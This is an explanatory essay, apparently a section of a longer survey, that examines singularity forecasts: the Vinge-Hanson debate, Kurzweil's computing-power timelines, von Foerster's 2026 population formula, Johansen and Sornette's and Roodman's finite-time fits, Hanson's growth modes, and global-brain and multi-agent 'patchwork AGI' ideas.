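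Economic predictions are less certain, but they cover more of ordinary life. Hanson estimated that if computers came to dominate the economy and total computing power kept growing at its 1998 rate, the economy would double perhaps every two years. He was not sure this was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. He added that people have always had more ideas than they could put into practice, so growth has long been limited by how fast society absorbs change. He also noted that computers had become enormously faster over the previous century without much increase in the rate of progress. Finney replied that there might still be too little computing power to make a difference, and that its effect might appear only above some threshold. If so, the record up to 1998 would not show whether more computing power would speed up progress.

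Vinge weakened his claim considerably, now saying that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. He conceded that he had no decisive argument against Hanson. He had come to find it plausible that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind would be no deeper than a person, but would have extraordinarily good intuition because it could draw on vast amounts of unconscious processing. He still instinctively favoured the stronger claim.

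Hanson conceded with the word "Uncle". He took Vinge to mean now only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans", and to be unwilling to defend his views on how soon or how fast. This is a little harsh, since Vinge had given reasons for both views, but the weaker claim is much harder to refute. Progress could become harder to understand and still be predictable in some respects.

Another participant, Michael Lorrey, suggested that the singularity was really a horizon, which recedes as people become more intelligent and can see further ahead. Vinge agreed that someone who became superhuman would see it that way. He still preferred the word "singularity" because he expected a change as great as that from a chimpanzee to a human, and doubted that anyone who went through it would remain the same person. If Lorrey is right, whether the future is unpredictable depends on who is predicting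 it, and people with amplified minds might see past a point that no one else could.

Vinge dropped this concession in a later talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*. He told his audience that events after the singularity are as unimaginable to people "as opera is to a flatworm", which makes long-term planning impractical unless the singularity fails to happen.

### Predicting moves and predicting outcomes

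Distinguishing between predicting a mind's actions and predicting their outcome resolves much of the disagreement. A weaker chess player can't predict every move of a much stronger one, because anyone who could do so could play those moves and be just as strong. But the weaker player can still predict with great confidence that the stronger player will win.

Vinge is therefore right that people could not write down a superhuman mind's inventions in advance, because that would mean inventing them, though some outcomes can still be predicted, as Hanson and Finney say. But we can predict that the stronger chess player will win because we know that player wants to win. If nobody knew what the player wanted, the player's skill would make the final position harder to predict, since a skilled player can bring about more of the possible positions.

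Selection allows some predictions about superhuman minds even when their aims are unknown. If many such minds copied themselves and competed for resources, the kinds that copied themselves most successfully would become common, whatever they thought about. This prediction would not apply to a single mind that had eliminated its rivals, because it would face no competition. Physics would still limit what that mind could do, but within those limits the future would depend on its aims.

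## Singularity dates drawn from growth curves

Ray Kurzweil, like Vinge, starts from the growth of computing power, but he gives exact years, predicting human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045. Other writers have fitted curves to past population or economic output and calculated when the curve would become vertical. Kurzweil's curve never becomes vertical, and 2045 is instead the year when he expects computing power to pass a level he chose himself.

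### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's law is that evolution, first of living things and then of technology, speeds up because each product helps to make the next. He gives the computer as an example in Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), a collection of short laws by scientists and other thinkers. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand. By 2004, they designed new computers on workstations that worked out many of the details, and largely automated factories built them. Kurzweil expects the acceleration to continue when technology fully controls its own development. That stage is Good's loop, but Kurzweil thinks the law already applied when people did nearly all the designing.

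Kurzweil gives a small model of the process in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). V is the computing power that a dollar buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. V rises in proportion to W, and W grows at a rate proportional to V, so both grow exponentially. He then adds that the world spends exponentially more on computing, which shortens the doubling time. He calls this double exponential growth, though the curve still has a finite value on every date. By his count, computing power per dollar doubled every three years in the early twentieth century, every two years in the 1950s and early 1960s, and every year by 2001.

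Kurzweil assumes that doubling knowledge doubles the rate at which people add to it, which is the case φ = 1 described earlier. His model leaves out the possibility that improvements become harder to find. If it were right, the eighteenfold rise in chip research that Thorstad describes should have made transistor counts double faster, but they kept doubling at a roughly steady pace.

The essay also claims that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. This figure follows if the rate doubles every decade and each decade is counted at its final rate, which gives 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + ... + 1,024) = 20,460 years. Counting each decade at its starting rate halves the total. Nobody could check either total, because there is no unit for progress in general.

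No single technology can keep doubling forever. Kurzweil accepts that each one follows an S-curve, and argues that when one levels off, engineers have more reason to look for a replacement, which then starts its own S-curve. He counts five such technologies in computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, the only one of the five that Moore's law describes.

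Kurzweil's best evidence is his series of computing power per dollar. *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) traces it from a German calculator of 1939 to a Google AI chip of 2023. After adjustment for inflation, the calculator performed less than a hundred-thousandth of a calculation per second per dollar, and the chip about 130 billion. That is some 54 doublings in 84 years, or one every 19 months. The chip's figure depends on low-precision arithmetic that suits neural networks but not most other work, so the recent end of the series overstates the gains for general computing. Even so, computing clearly became cheaper at a roughly exponential rate through several changes of technology.

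### From computing power to 2029 and 2045

In his 2005 book, Kurzweil estimated that 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second would be enough to match a human brain, and expected $1,000 to buy that much by about 2020. He expected the software to take most of another decade and to come largely from studying how the brain works. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, he has often said that AI will match people at every kind of task by 2029.

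Kurzweil based the later date on a second calculation. He multiplied 10<sup>16</sup> by ten billion people to get 10<sup>26</sup> calculations per second for all human brains together, and expected $1,000 to buy this much by the mid-2040s. If the world then spent a trillion dollars a year on computing, it would add a billion times the capacity of all human brains each year. He considered this change deep enough to call the singularity, and set the date at 2045.

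In the same book, he expected that by the early 2030s the machines built in a single year would match all human brains, but he did not think this would expand human intelligence enough to count as the singularity. His date therefore depends on both the trend and his judgement of how much expansion is enough.

Kurzweil expects people to merge with machines in 2045 rather than be left behind by them. Tiny robots would enter the brain through its blood vessels and link it to computers elsewhere. In his 2001 essay, he also predicts people who live on as software, and an intelligence that spreads through the universe at the speed of light. But the computing series does not measure how well anyone can connect a computer to a brain, and Vinge had already pointed out how hard it would be to place the electrodes. Chips could become a million times cheaper while surgery and medical trials continued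 at their usual pace.

Kurzweil's timetable also leaves sixteen years between human-level AI and the singularity. If Good was right, machines as capable as their designers should set off an intelligence explosion well before then. Kurzweil's schedule would fit a world in which AI systems helped with research but progress only continued along the old trend.

The 2024 book keeps both years. It puts much more weight on neural networks and language models, which had advanced without anyone copying the brain in detail. Kurzweil now describes the singularity as when people add millions of times their biological computing power. He also lowers his figure for the brain a hundredfold, to 10<sup>14</sup> calculations per second.

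The lower estimate matters because hardware had fallen behind his forecast. By his own series, $1,000 bought about 1.3 × 10<sup>14</sup> calculations per second in 2023. Adjusted for inflation, that is roughly a fiftieth of what he had expected by 2020, but it is enough to match the brain on the new estimate. He had already mentioned estimates near 10<sup>14</sup> in 2005 and called the larger figure conservative. At one doubling every 19 months, a hundredfold difference in the estimate moves the date by about ten years.

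### Objections to Kurzweil

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis drew the opposite conclusion from similar evidence. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), he collected thirteen lists of milestones since the Big Bang, in which the gaps shorten towards the present. He fitted both an exponential curve and an S-curve to them and preferred the S-curve, on which the rate of change had already peaked and would decline from then on. He later argued that Kurzweil had mistaken the early part of an S-curve for an exponential.

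Kurzweil replies that one S-curve gives way to the next, and that the physical limits of computing are far above the capacity of the human brain. He is probably right about the limits, but they don't guarantee that a new technology will be ready when the old one levels off. Five successful replacements make a sixth fairly likely, but we can't predict its date from them.

Critics also suspected that Kurzweil had picked milestones to suit his curve. To answer them, he plotted fifteen lists from different sources, including some that Modis had compiled, and found the same pattern in each. This rules out a purely personal bias, but all the lists date from about the same time, and people remember recent events in more detail than ancient ones. A historian in 1900 might have listed the railway, the telegraph, the telephone and electric light close together and found that the milestones converged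 on 1900. The method also treats all milestones as equally important, and nobody knows how to measure a milestone's importance.

The step from hardware to ability is a bigger problem for Kurzweil's 2029 date. In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that software does not improve exponentially as hardware does. They also expected brain research to slow as it uncovered more complexity. Kurzweil answered that the genome limits how complicated the brain's design can be. He estimated that the genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, roughly half of which specifies the brain. He also cited a planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000.

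The planning problem is good evidence that software can improve quickly, at least on a well-defined task. The argument from the genome is weaker. A short description of the brain may exist without anyone being able to find it, and the genome works only inside a living cell, which supplies much of what is required.

Large AI models offer a rough test of the idea that enough computing power brings human-level ability. A brain that performs 10<sup>14</sup> calculations per second would perform about 10<sup>23</sup> in thirty years. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> calculations to train GPT-4, which came out in 2023. That is about 200 times the brain's total, or twice the total using Kurzweil's older estimate of the brain's speed. GPT-4 was remarkable, but it could not do nearly all intellectual work as well as people. Cheap computing made such systems possible, but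 no one could have told from a chart of its price how capable they would be.

### A population that reaches infinity

The best-known finite-time forecast is about human population rather than computers. In *Doomsday* (1960), the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two students, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, predicted that the human population would reach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years.

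Biologists usually assume that crowding slows growth, because animals compete for food and attract predators. Von Foerster and colleagues suggested that people are different because they communicate. A larger population can cooperate in more ways, so it protects itself better against nature and grows faster still. They assumed that the growth rate rises roughly in proportion to the number of people, and derived a formula for the population N in year t:

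N = 1.79 × 10<sup>11</sup> / (2026.87 − t)<sup>0.99</sup>

They fitted the curve's three parameters to 24 estimates of world population between the year 0 and 1958. The estimates typically differ from the curve by about 7 percent. On this curve, the population doubles in about half the time remaining before the final date. Doubling takes 50 years a century before that date and six months a year before it, which is shorter than a human pregnancy.

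The fitted date had an error of plus or minus 5.5 years, so the fit could not identify a day. The decimal 0.87 corresponds to 13 November, which was also von Foerster's birthday. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, calls the choice of day a joke.

The table compares the formula with population counts, which come mostly from the United Nations.

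| Year | Formula (billions) | Count (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 |
| 13 November 2026 | Infinite | 8.3 |

The date has now passed. The last count is from *Data końca świata 2026. Czy prognoza fizyka była błędna?* (2026), an article on the Polish news site Interia, which also reports that the United Nations expects world population to peak at about 10.3 billion in 2084.

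For three decades the formula seemed to predict world population well, and if anything its predictions were too low. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published an update in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reports that the population began to fall behind the formula around 1993.

The growth rate had fallen below the formula's much earlier. The formula requires a growth rate of 0.99 divided by the number of years left until the predicted date, which was 1.5 percent in 1960, 2.1 percent in 1980 and 14 percent in 2020. The actual rate had peaked at about 2.1 percent by 1970. When Umpleby wrote his update, the formula required 2.5 percent a year and the population was growing at about 1.7 percent. The population was still larger than the formula predicted only because it had grown faster than the formula required in the 1960s and early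 1970s.

### Why the population curve failed

A model by the economist Michael Kremer, published in 1993, helps to explain both the long success of the curve and its failure. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, set out its three assumptions:

1. Output depends on the number of people and on their technology.
2. Output per person stays at subsistence level, so any extra output goes to feed more people.
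3. Technology grows at a rate proportional to the population, because more people have more ideas.

The first two assumptions imply that the population can grow only as fast as technology allows, so its growth rate is a fixed multiple of technology's growth rate. The third assumption is that technology's growth rate is proportional to the population. The population's growth rate is therefore proportional to its size, which is almost exactly von Foerster's formula.

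Kremer had evidence apart from the shape of the curve. If more people have more ideas, larger regions should have progressed faster than smaller ones while they were cut off from each other. Technology did advance furthest in Eurasia and Africa together, less far in the Americas, less again in Australia, and least in Tasmania.

The second assumption stopped being true when people began having fewer children as they became richer, a change demographers call the demographic transition. The world birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, according to IBTimes UK. People kept having ideas and output kept growing, but the extra output no longer led to a larger population.

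The demographer Dalkhat Ediev finds that the formula fits the data extraordinarily well from 1600 to the mid-twentieth century, according to Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*. The economist Javier Birchenall says in the same article that the error was to turn temporary demographic changes into a timeless law.

The mathematics was also unreliable near the date. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives the same kind of curve from a more general equation, using an approximation that works only while the population's effect on its own growth is small, which is no longer true as the date approaches. But growth would be even faster without the approximation, so more careful mathematics would not have corrected the forecast.

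Von Foerster probably did not believe the prediction himself. He had trained as a magician, and the historian Alan MacEachern, who studied his papers for *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, describes the essay as deadpan throughout. Von Foerster and his two coauthors first planned to have humanity "choke" to death, then settled on "squeezed". They also ran the formula backwards, which put the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. MacEachern sees a serious purpose behind this. Von Foerster thought that people had escaped the natural checks on their numbers and would have to regulate themselves. The paper proposes a "peoplo-stat" to hold families to just over two children, but birth rates later fell in most of the world without one.

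### Johansen and Sornette's 2052

Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette looked for a finite-time singularity in population, world output and stock prices. They concluded that all three pointed to the same date, 2052 plus or minus ten years. They used "singularity" to mean an abrupt change of regime. The futures they considered included a long recession, a society that values knowledge above material wealth, and the colonisation of other planets. They did not consider a machine that designs better machines.

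Their first difficulty was that many curves fitted almost equally well. A curve with an early date and a gentle bend can look much like one with a late date and a sharp bend. They dealt with this by adding oscillations that become shorter as the date approaches, a pattern that they had found before stock market crashes. The choice of curve made a large difference to the date:

| Data | Curve | Date |
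|---|---|---|
| World population | Smooth | 2078 |
| World population | With oscillations, best fit | 2056 |
| World population | With oscillations, second-best fit | 2079 |
| Dow Jones share index | Smooth | 2068 |
| Standard & Poor's share index | Smooth | 2067 |
| Dow Jones share index | With oscillations that change speed | 2053 |

Johansen and Sornette got the margin of ten years by adding or removing a few population figures and repeating the fit. Seven of the eight versions gave dates within the margin. The eighth used only data up to 1970 and gave a significantly different result, so anyone applying the method that year would have announced a different date. The margin also covers only changes in the data, and the date from their own smooth curve for population falls 16 years outside it.

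The oscillating curve follows the population figures far more closely, with about a quarter of the error. But it has seven adjustable numbers, and there are few population figures for most of the past two thousand years. The agreement with the economy is weaker than it sounds, because Johansen and Sornette did not estimate a date from world output. They tried 2040, 2050 and 2060, and all three fit the data reasonably well. The agreement depends mainly on the Dow Jones index, for which they rejected most of the fits because the values looked unreasonable.

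The preferred fit also implied that the Dow would reach 36,000 to 40,000 between 2018 and 2020. It ended 2020 at about 30,600 and passed 36,000 in late 2021. The forecast was respectable for a share index over twenty years, although other writers of the time made similar forecasts that did not involve a singularity.

Population growth had been slowing for thirty years when the paper appeared. Johansen and Sornette replied that real systems always smooth out a singularity. A spinning coin, for example, turns faster and faster as it settles, until friction stops it. They took the slowdown as a sign that humanity had entered the transition. This could be true, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because both faster and slower growth would count in its favour.

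### World output and Hanson's growth modes

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), the researcher David Roodman fitted a growth model to estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, since 10,000 BCE. In the model, a larger economy tends to grow faster, but random shocks also raise or lower growth each year, and by changing the size of the economy they affect its later growth too. The model therefore gives a range of possible futures with probabilities attached. Output goes to infinity in nearly all of them, and the median year in which it does so is 2047.

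For a less extreme threshold, *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* reports a 50 percent chance that world output will be growing by at least 30 percent a year by 2043. At that rate the economy doubles in about two years and eight months, compared with more than twenty years at 3 percent.

Roodman found that most historical growth rates were near the middle of the range the model would have predicted. Recent history gives the model less support. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that output per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, although world output accelerated greatly over the past 10,000 years. He explains both by the demographic transition. Before it, extra output led to more people, so growth could accelerate. After it, the number of researchers grew slowly while the problems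 they faced became harder, and growth held steady.

Roodman concluded that if the patterns of history continue, some kind of economic explosion is likely, most plausibly through AI, and that it would be large but finite. He did not present 2047 as a firm forecast, but he took the result as a sign that the human trajectory is unstable.

In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Robin Hanson fitted similar data with a series of exponential curves instead of a finite-time curve. He divided economic history into hunting, farming and industry, each with its own constant growth rate. Each mode multiplied world output by a few hundred and grew about a hundred times as fast as the one before. Industry doubles output about every 15 years, so a new mode with the same advantage would double it in about 55 days. Multiplying output by a few hundred takes about eight doublings, or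 120 years at industry's rate. Hanson concluded that a new mode might appear within a century.

Hanson said that the evidence only weakly suggested this, and he was right to be cautious, because the record contains just two changes of mode, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry. Two cases cannot establish how large a typical jump is. His method also does not explain what would cause the next jump, and his ideas about the cause do not come from the curve.

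Steps of this kind are hard to distinguish from one smooth acceleration. Johansen and Sornette report that Hanson also plotted world output assuming a singularity in 2050, and the points fell on a reasonably straight line with wobbles where the mode changed. But Roodman's curve implies that the growth rate should already tend to rise as the economy expands, whereas under Hanson's modes it could stay at the industrial rate for decades and then jump. Even in the new mode, output would never reach infinity.

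### Whether the ancient data support a finite-time curve

Nobody counted the world's population in 1000 CE or 5000 BCE, so scholars estimate it from settlements, farmland and scattered tax records, and then fill the gaps. Johansen and Sornette admit that the population figures for past centuries all come from some sort of statistical model. A curve that passes smoothly through these figures may partly reflect the estimators' assumptions.

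Estimates of ancient output add little evidence beyond estimates of ancient population. Most people lived near subsistence before 1800, so an estimate of output in Roman times is largely an estimate of population multiplied by a fixed income per person. Roodman's output series therefore has much the same weakness as von Foerster's population series.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher then at Oxford, argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that the early figures are too unreliable to show continuous acceleration. He thought the evidence might equally well fit slow growth followed by a single large change around the Industrial Revolution. Such a change might never recur, whereas continuous acceleration would give some reason to expect further acceleration.

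Yakovenko's reconstruction of population since 10,000 BCE supports each side in part. Growth accelerated before industrialization, as a finite-time model requires, but a single curve does not fit the whole record. He finds that the population grew exponentially until about 3000 BCE, by a factor of 2.7 every 2,800 years. Growth then accelerated gradually until about 1700, when its speed roughly quadrupled. From 1700 to 2000, the population followed a curve like von Foerster's, with a singularity in 2030.

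The curve that Yakovenko fits to the data before 1700 reaches infinity in the year 3130, eleven centuries later than the curve for the later data. Von Foerster and colleagues had claimed that Elizabeth I, who died in 1603, could have predicted their date to within 110 years, and Napoleon to within 30. If she had used Yakovenko's pre-1700 curve, she would have been wrong by more than a thousand years.

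Even the modern data leave the date uncertain. Johansen and Sornette could fit the population record reasonably well with 2030, 2040 or 2050 by changing how sharply the curve bends. *End of the world in 2026?* finds that a date around 2100 also fits reasonably well if the exponent in von Foerster's formula rises from 0.99 to 1.17. Yakovenko rejects dates as late as 2040 because they conflict with the slowdown after 2000, but his argument assumes a particular formula for how growth slows.

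That formula predicts that the population will peak at 8.23 billion in 2030 and fall to 5.8 billion by 2062. The count of 8.3 billion in November 2026 is already above this peak, though the World Bank figures that Yakovenko uses are slightly lower than those of the United Nations. The predicted fall is even less plausible, since the population would shrink by nearly a third in 32 years. The formula predicts this fall because it is symmetric, so the population must decline as fast as it rose, and it uses no forecast of births and deaths.

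### What a curve can show without a measured mechanism

A fitted curve can show that the growth rate was not constant. The world's population took more than 1,600 years to double from 300 million and only 39 years to double from three billion, so a single exponential cannot describe both periods, even if the ancient figures are wrong by a factor of two. A curve that reaches infinity on a particular date also shows that the pattern of growth must change before then, but not what will replace it.

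Tracking the mechanism behind a growth forecast can show earlier that the forecast is failing. Women had about five children each in the early 1960s and about three and a half in the late 1980s. This decline showed that extra output was no longer producing extra people in the way von Foerster's forecast required, years before the total population fell behind his curve.

AI could restore the missing step if extra output paid for machines that did research. Davidson considers this the main way growth might exceed 30 percent a year before 2100. The speed of this feedback loop would depend on how much harder ideas become to find and how cheaply people could build the machines, and we can't estimate either from ancient population figures.

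## A global network of people and machines as the superintelligence

Von Foerster's population formula assumed that people achieve more when there are more of them to communicate with. Supporters of the global brain take this idea much further and expect a network of people, software and sensors to become superhuman because of the links among its members, even if no single person or machine in it does. Heylighen's *Conceptions of a Global Brain* describes a system that makes decisions, solves problems and discovers new ideas without anyone controlling it. Last (2020) calls this a "distributed singularity" in *Global Brain*.

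In this account, the network could improve by gaining members, giving them better tools or connecting them better, without any machine having to design a better machine. Nobody would switch the network on, so there might be no particular day when it became superhuman.

### From the World Brain to the metasystem transition

The idea is older than the internet. In the nineteenth century, the philosopher Herbert Spencer argued that society is an organism whose parts depend on each other more and more as it grows. But he thought the comparison failed for the mind, because no single part of a society feels and thinks for the rest.

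Other writers wanted a shared memory. In 1935 Paul Otlet, a Belgian pioneer of information science, imagined machinery that would record everything in the world as it happened and let anyone read about it on a screen from an armchair. H. G. Wells's *World Brain* (1938) proposed a permanent world encyclopaedia that a large staff would keep up to date. Wells hoped it would lead to world peace. Wikipedia comes close to the shared memory they wanted. Neither man was describing a mind, however, because an encyclopaedia contains only what people have already found out.

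The French palaeontologist and Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin believed that evolution produces more consciousness as it produces more complexity. He expected the human brain to be followed by the noosphere, a worldwide network of thought and communication that would eventually form a "super-consciousness". The physicist Peter Russell named the idea the "global brain" in 1982.

Gottfried Mayer-Kress, a complexity theorist, later tried to make the idea more scientific. He argued that complex systems shift to a new level of organisation once they have enough parts, and that the world would soon have about 10 billion people, roughly the number of neurons he attributed to a brain. Heylighen calls this a coarse analogy and notes that the brain has closer to 100 billion neurons. The argument would be weak even if the numbers matched, because counting the parts does not show whether their connections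 can produce thought.

In 1977, the computer scientist Valentin Turchin described the metasystem transition, in which separate parts join under a new level of control, as single cells did when they formed bodies. He predicted that direct links between people's nervous systems would next join them into one superbeing.

Such transitions have happened, but biologists think they are rare because of free riders, members that benefit from the group without contributing, as a cancer cell does in a body. Heylighen concludes that humanity is not yet a superorganism. Kevin Kelly's *Evidence of a Global SuperOrganism* suggests also testing whether the members need the group to reproduce, as ants need their colony. People can reproduce without the internet. Kelly applies the idea of a superorganism to the world's computers, which come closer to passing this test, since nobody could build a modern computer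 without using many others.

Heylighen and the social scientist Donald Campbell proposed a solution to the free-rider problem. People who communicate closely tend to adopt the majority's rules, so a free rider is under strong pressure to conform. Groups whose rules encourage cooperation then outcompete the others, and better communication lets the groups grow. This could explain how cooperation spread among tribes and nations, but it works less well for a group that includes the whole world, which would have no rivals to compete with. Pressure to conform could also make the network less intelligent, because a scientist with a correct new theory is at first the only person who believes it.

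### How the network would learn

Heylighen wanted a mechanism as well as a metaphor, so in the 1990s he and his student Johan Bollen designed algorithms for a web that would learn from its users. Suppose a thousand readers a day go from a page about headaches to a page about medicines, and from there to a page about aspirin. Each visit strengthens the links along the way, and eventually the web adds a direct link from headaches to aspirin, which saves later readers a step. The idea comes from Hebb's theory that connections between neurons grow stronger with use, a theory Good modified for his account of the brain.

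Communication also becomes easier, which gives the web more to learn from. Sharing information does not use it up, and someone who publishes a program or an article often gets corrections and a better reputation in return. Heylighen thinks this removes much of the incentive for free riding. People can also cooperate without planning together. One person writes a poor Wikipedia article, a second notices and fixes an error, and a third adds a photograph. Biologists call this stigmergy, in which each action leaves a trace that prompts the next, as when an ant follows a trail that other ants have left.

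The network gets its knowledge and values from its users. Nobody has to program a goal into it, because the links that people find useful become stronger. It also keeps learning from new users and events. Heylighen saw this openness as the main difference between the network and an isolated program that rewrites its own code, which he expected to settle at a fixed point.

The weakness of the mechanism is that it reinforces what people use, whether or not it is true or good for them. If many readers follow a link to a false story, the algorithm makes the story easier to find. *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (Schneider, 2024) describes how social media platforms promote emotional material because it keeps people on the site, which strengthens beliefs they already hold. Wikipedia does better because its contributors check each other's work. Heylighen's links could therefore make a network more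 intelligent or merely better at giving people what they habitually click on, depending on what its users reward.

### Bostrom's collective superintelligence

Bostrom describes a similar but broader concept, collective superintelligence, in which many smaller intellects together vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general fields. These intellects could be people, machines or both, and they need not be spread around the world. He distinguishes collective superintelligence from speed and quality superintelligence, much as Vinge distinguished weak from strong superhumanity.

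According to *Superintelligence 5*, another guide for the online reading group, a collective is best at tasks that its members can divide up and do at the same time. Work they can't divide is a bottleneck of the kind Thorstad describes, however many members join, whereas a single fast mind would speed up that work too.

The guide's writer suspects that a fast enough single mind could do anything a collective could. Groups benefit from members with different knowledge and approaches, but a fast mind could try different approaches one after another. The writer also notes that organisations think slowly. If someone steals chewing gum from a shop, an employee can react at once, but the company may have taken months to work out the procedure the employee follows.

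Bostrom thinks that each form of superintelligence could eventually create the others, so a collective superintelligence might matter most because of the other forms it created. If a global network designed a superhuman machine, it would be a route to Good's intelligence explosion as well as an alternative to it.

### Schneider's Global Brain Argument

The philosopher Susan Schneider sets out the most explicit argument that people are becoming part of a global brain. It has four premises:

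1. AI keeps improving until there is at least one "hyperintelligent" system. This can be a superintelligence or a "savant", which is far better than people at some things and has serious deficits in others.
2. At least one hyperintelligent system is a global brain, with an integrated presence across the internet that includes or cooperates with leading apps and search engines.
3. People become two-way nodes in this system, which both send information to it and receive feedback from it.
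4. If the first three premises hold, these people are part of a global brain.

She concludes that people who are "wired in" become part of a global brain, even without brain implants. A beach camera that only sends pictures is a one-way node, but someone who scrolls through social media is already a two-way node, because the algorithm learns from their behaviour and changes what they see.

Schneider considers the first and third premises already true, because she counts today's language models as savants. The fourth follows almost automatically from her definition of a global brain, which lists human users among its possible nodes. She thinks the second premise will be true within five to ten years, if it isn't yet. She completed the paper on 19 January 2025, so her estimate runs from early 2030 to early 2035.

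She defines a global brain as a complex adaptive system, whose many parts adapt to each other without complete central control, as in an economy. It must also draw on a large amount of internet content and have many of the brain's abilities, such as memory and prediction. It must either pursue its own goals or be under an organisation's control, which she calls being "leashed in".

Schneider's global brain does not have to be superintelligent, because a savant is enough. Someone could accept her whole argument and still doubt that any network will greatly exceed the best people in nearly all intellectual work. She does not claim that the whole internet will become one mind or that a global brain would be conscious.

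It would be hard to tell whether Schneider's forecast had failed, because a global brain could exist in 2035 without anyone having found it. She suspects that governments may have secret systems that combine public networks with their own data. One app can also belong to several networks at once, so even specialists may not know where each network begins and ends. Google's services use capable AI, draw on the web and respond to billions of people under one company's control. Whether they already count as a global brain depends mainly on how much a global brain must organise itself, and Schneider gives no threshold.

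### Vikoulov's Syntellect

The futurist Vikoulov (2016) predicts in *The Syntellect Emergence* that billions of closely connected people, superintelligent machines and trillions of sensors will form a single global mind, the Syntellect. People would replace their smartphones with exocortices, devices that work as extensions of the brain. He calls the result the Cybernetic Singularity, when the whole civilisation will "feel like one nerve".

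This combines a claim about problem-solving with a claim about consciousness, and either could be true without the other. A team of engineers can design a chip that none of them could design alone, but few people think the team has experiences of its own. Conversely, people whose brains shared one stream of experience might be worse at solving problems than they were separately, perhaps because they could no longer disagree.

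Researchers could test the first claim by giving the same problems to linked and unlinked groups, but Vikoulov proposes no test for the second. He supports it mainly by comparison with single cells joining to form organisms, a transition that produced trees and mushrooms as well as animals with minds. So even if consciousness requires greater integration, integration alone is not enough to produce it.

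He gives no year for the Syntellect. He says that people could create simulated universes with self-aware inhabitants "before long", and expects the main change to begin once human-level AI and exocortices exist. His prediction therefore can't be tested until people have both.

Bostrom raises a practical objection to plans that depend on wiring brains together. In a passage that *A visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence* quotes, he argues that sending more data into a brain would barely speed up its thinking, because interpreting the data takes almost the whole brain. Engineers would have to upgrade nearly all of the brain, and anyone who could do that could build a human-level AI without the surgery. This is a serious problem for Turchin and Vikoulov, but it does not affect Heylighen's web, because its users can read and write as they always have.

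### Networks of AI agents

Until recently, people did nearly all of the thinking in any such network. AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks using software tools, could now do much of it.

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, argue that the familiar picture of a single machine improving itself until it has godlike intelligence is almost certainly wrong. They attribute earlier intelligence explosions to new forms of social organisation, not to better individual brains. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew. Language let people build on what earlier generations knew, and writing made large institutions possible. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand their role in the wider economy, but the system worked anyway.

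One view is that the next intelligence explosion will come from eight billion people working with hundreds of billions of AI agents, and eventually trillions. An agent with a hard problem could copy itself, give each copy part of the work and combine the results. A copy that got stuck could do the same with its own part.

They use "intelligence explosion" in a different sense from Good. Language and writing greatly increased what people could do, but over thousands of years and without anyone designing a more capable brain. This history is good evidence that organisation matters, but it does not show that the next increase will be fast. It is also weak evidence against a single superhuman machine. People had to rely on organisation partly because they could not enlarge their brains, as Yudkowsky pointed out, whereas engineers can enlarge a machine.

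Evans and colleagues also cite an experiment on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The steps written by two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, often resembled a debate, with objections raised and claims checked from different perspectives. The researchers encouraged more of this debate and concluded that it accounts for the models' greater accuracy on hard problems. Training that rewarded only correct answers also made such debates more common.

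This is evidence that debate improves reasoning, but the debate takes place inside one model. If a single model can generate its own criticism, a network is less necessary, so the result fits the view that Evans and colleagues reject about as well as it fits theirs.

They see early signs of a larger agent society in Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. *Autoreflection* (2026) reports that the site opened on 28 January 2026, and describes its posts as a "uniquely messy corpus". On a similar site for papers by agents, the participants in one discussion might have been a single agent, its subagents or people pretending to be agents. Such sites are weak evidence about machine societies until researchers can tell who is writing.

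In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to do any task that people routinely do. They argue that it might first appear in a group of agents that each fall short of it, which they call patchwork AGI. For example, a group of agents could produce a financial report that none of them could produce alone. One agent could assign the work, a second could search for company filings, a third could extract the figures and a fourth could write and run code to analyse them.

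The strongest argument for a patchwork AGI is economic. The best model is too expensive for most tasks, so firms have reason to use cheaper specialists and a program that sends each task to the right one. Shared communication standards make it easier for agents to find each other and exchange work. If connecting agents remains costly, the network will stay sparse and a patchwork AGI will take longer to appear. If the cost falls to almost nothing, general ability might emerge suddenly, perhaps when someone introduces a better program for dividing up tasks.

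The patchwork could also include people. Tomašev and colleagues would still count it as AGI, in a weaker sense, if people did only narrow jobs while the agents set the goals and coordinated the work. This condition addresses a problem with mixed networks, since a group containing capable people can easily do whatever people can do.

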